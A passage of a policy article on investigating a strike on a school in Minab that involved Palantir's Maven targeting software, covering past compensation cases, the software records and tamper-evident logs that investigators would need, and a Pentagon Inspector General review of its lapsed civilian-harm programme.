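| Drone strike, Kabul, 2021 | None | None | The Pentagon promised condolence payments without publishing an amount |

The United States prosecuted nobody in any of the four cases. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had jurisdiction over the war and could have investigated the Belgrade bombing, but a committee advising its prosecutor recommended against it, partly because the senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency. People can therefore avoid investigation partly because the database they relied on was wrong.

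The payments varied more with the claimant than with the harm. The settlement with Iran averaged about $249,000 per victim, some 40 times what a family received for a death in Kunduz. Iran had a case before an international court, and China had a damaged relationship with the United States that Washington wanted to repair, but the Afghan families had neither. The United States made the payments without accepting legal liability, so they set no precedent for later claimants.

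Four famous cases can't show how the military handles ordinary mistakes, many of which never become public. But they suggest that families from Minab are unlikely to see a trial, and that any payment may depend on relations between two governments that have been at war. The settlement over the airliner took almost eight years.

### What an investigator needs

An investigator has to distinguish between malicious conduct, a technical fault and a systemic problem. Just Security's earlier article on military AI and investigations notes that the law of war doesn't specify what evidence states must collect, although the Red Cross recommends that they use all feasible means to gather and preserve it. For a strike that involved decision-support software, an army would have to keep a record of what the software did and what its users saw at the time, in addition to the usual videos and witness statements.

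| Saved evidence | What it would show about the strike on the clinic |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | Whether the software used only the 2016 record or also had a recent photograph |
| Software version and settings | Whether a warning about old data existed that day, and whether anyone had switched it off |
| A copy of the screen | Whether the colonel could see the date 2016 |
| Times and actions | Whether she opened the video of patients at the door, and for how long |

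Rerunning the software later is a poor substitute for a record of its original output. Palantir has added checks to Maven since the Minab strike, so today's version might flag the school even if February's could not. A language model may also give a different answer to the same question, so an army needs to save the original answer as well as the model and the prompt.

People involved in the Minab inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. They said staff entered the school into Maven along with other candidates and that it "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. Their account doesn't make clear whether the software moved the school up the list or staff put it there themselves. A saved copy of the ranking and its inputs could show which.

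Investigators should be careful when interpreting records of how long an officer had a file open. A colonel who had a file open for ten minutes may have read it closely or left her desk. A record of twenty seconds is more informative, because nobody can examine an hour of video in that time. Officers who know that software is timing them may also learn to leave files open, so investigators should give more weight to what they opened and what they changed.

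Logs are useful only if nobody can quietly alter them. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. The basic idea is simple. The software runs each log entry through a function that produces a short code, called a hash, and includes the previous entry's code in the calculation:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

If someone later changes "dismissed alert" to "no alert" in entry 40, the code for that entry and every code after it change. An army can use this method without a blockchain by sending the latest code each day to an outside body, such as an inspector general, which can then detect any rewriting of earlier entries. The method can't show that an entry was true when the software recorded it, or recover a screen that nobody saved.

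### The inspector general's report on civilian harm

Investigators also need people who know what happened on the ground. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the plan's progress in a report dated 13 May.

By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly carried out seven of the objectives and partly carried out the other four. It had hired specialists, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and was building a shared data system due to come into use in October 2025. But fifteen parts of the department reported trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions.

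That February, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. By April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision. In the meantime, the department stopped funding the data system and holding committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. One military command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the deadline.

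The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the review came out, the commander of the war in Iran said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The unfunded database could have helped them do so. A former head of harm assessment at the protection centre nonetheless called the review a "whitewash" that understated the damage.

The inspector general wrote that the department "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which a federal statute requires it to have. A Just Security article on the review goes further and says that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the statute. The inspector general's wording leaves open the possibility that the department could perform the required tasks in some other way, but the inspector general also found that it lacked many of the people and tools meant for them.

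The review covers the whole department and doesn't assess the Minab strike. Officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times linked the two. They said cuts of roughly 90% across several teams had left fewer than 20 civilian-harm staff, and that Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school site. Site reviews of this kind, which include mapping where civilians live and gather, weren't mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

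It is unclear whether the specialists would have caught the mistake. If they had worked only from the target record, they would have missed it like everyone else. But their job was to look for civilians rather than confirm a military target, so they had a better reason than most to search for the building online.

The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon's policy office write a plan to comply with the statute. The office replied that it was already reviewing the programme and disagreed that it needed one. The inspector general therefore listed the recommendation as unresolved and asked for a fuller answer by 12 June. In October, Central Command hosted a symposium in Tampa on reducing civilian harm, according to The Straits Times.
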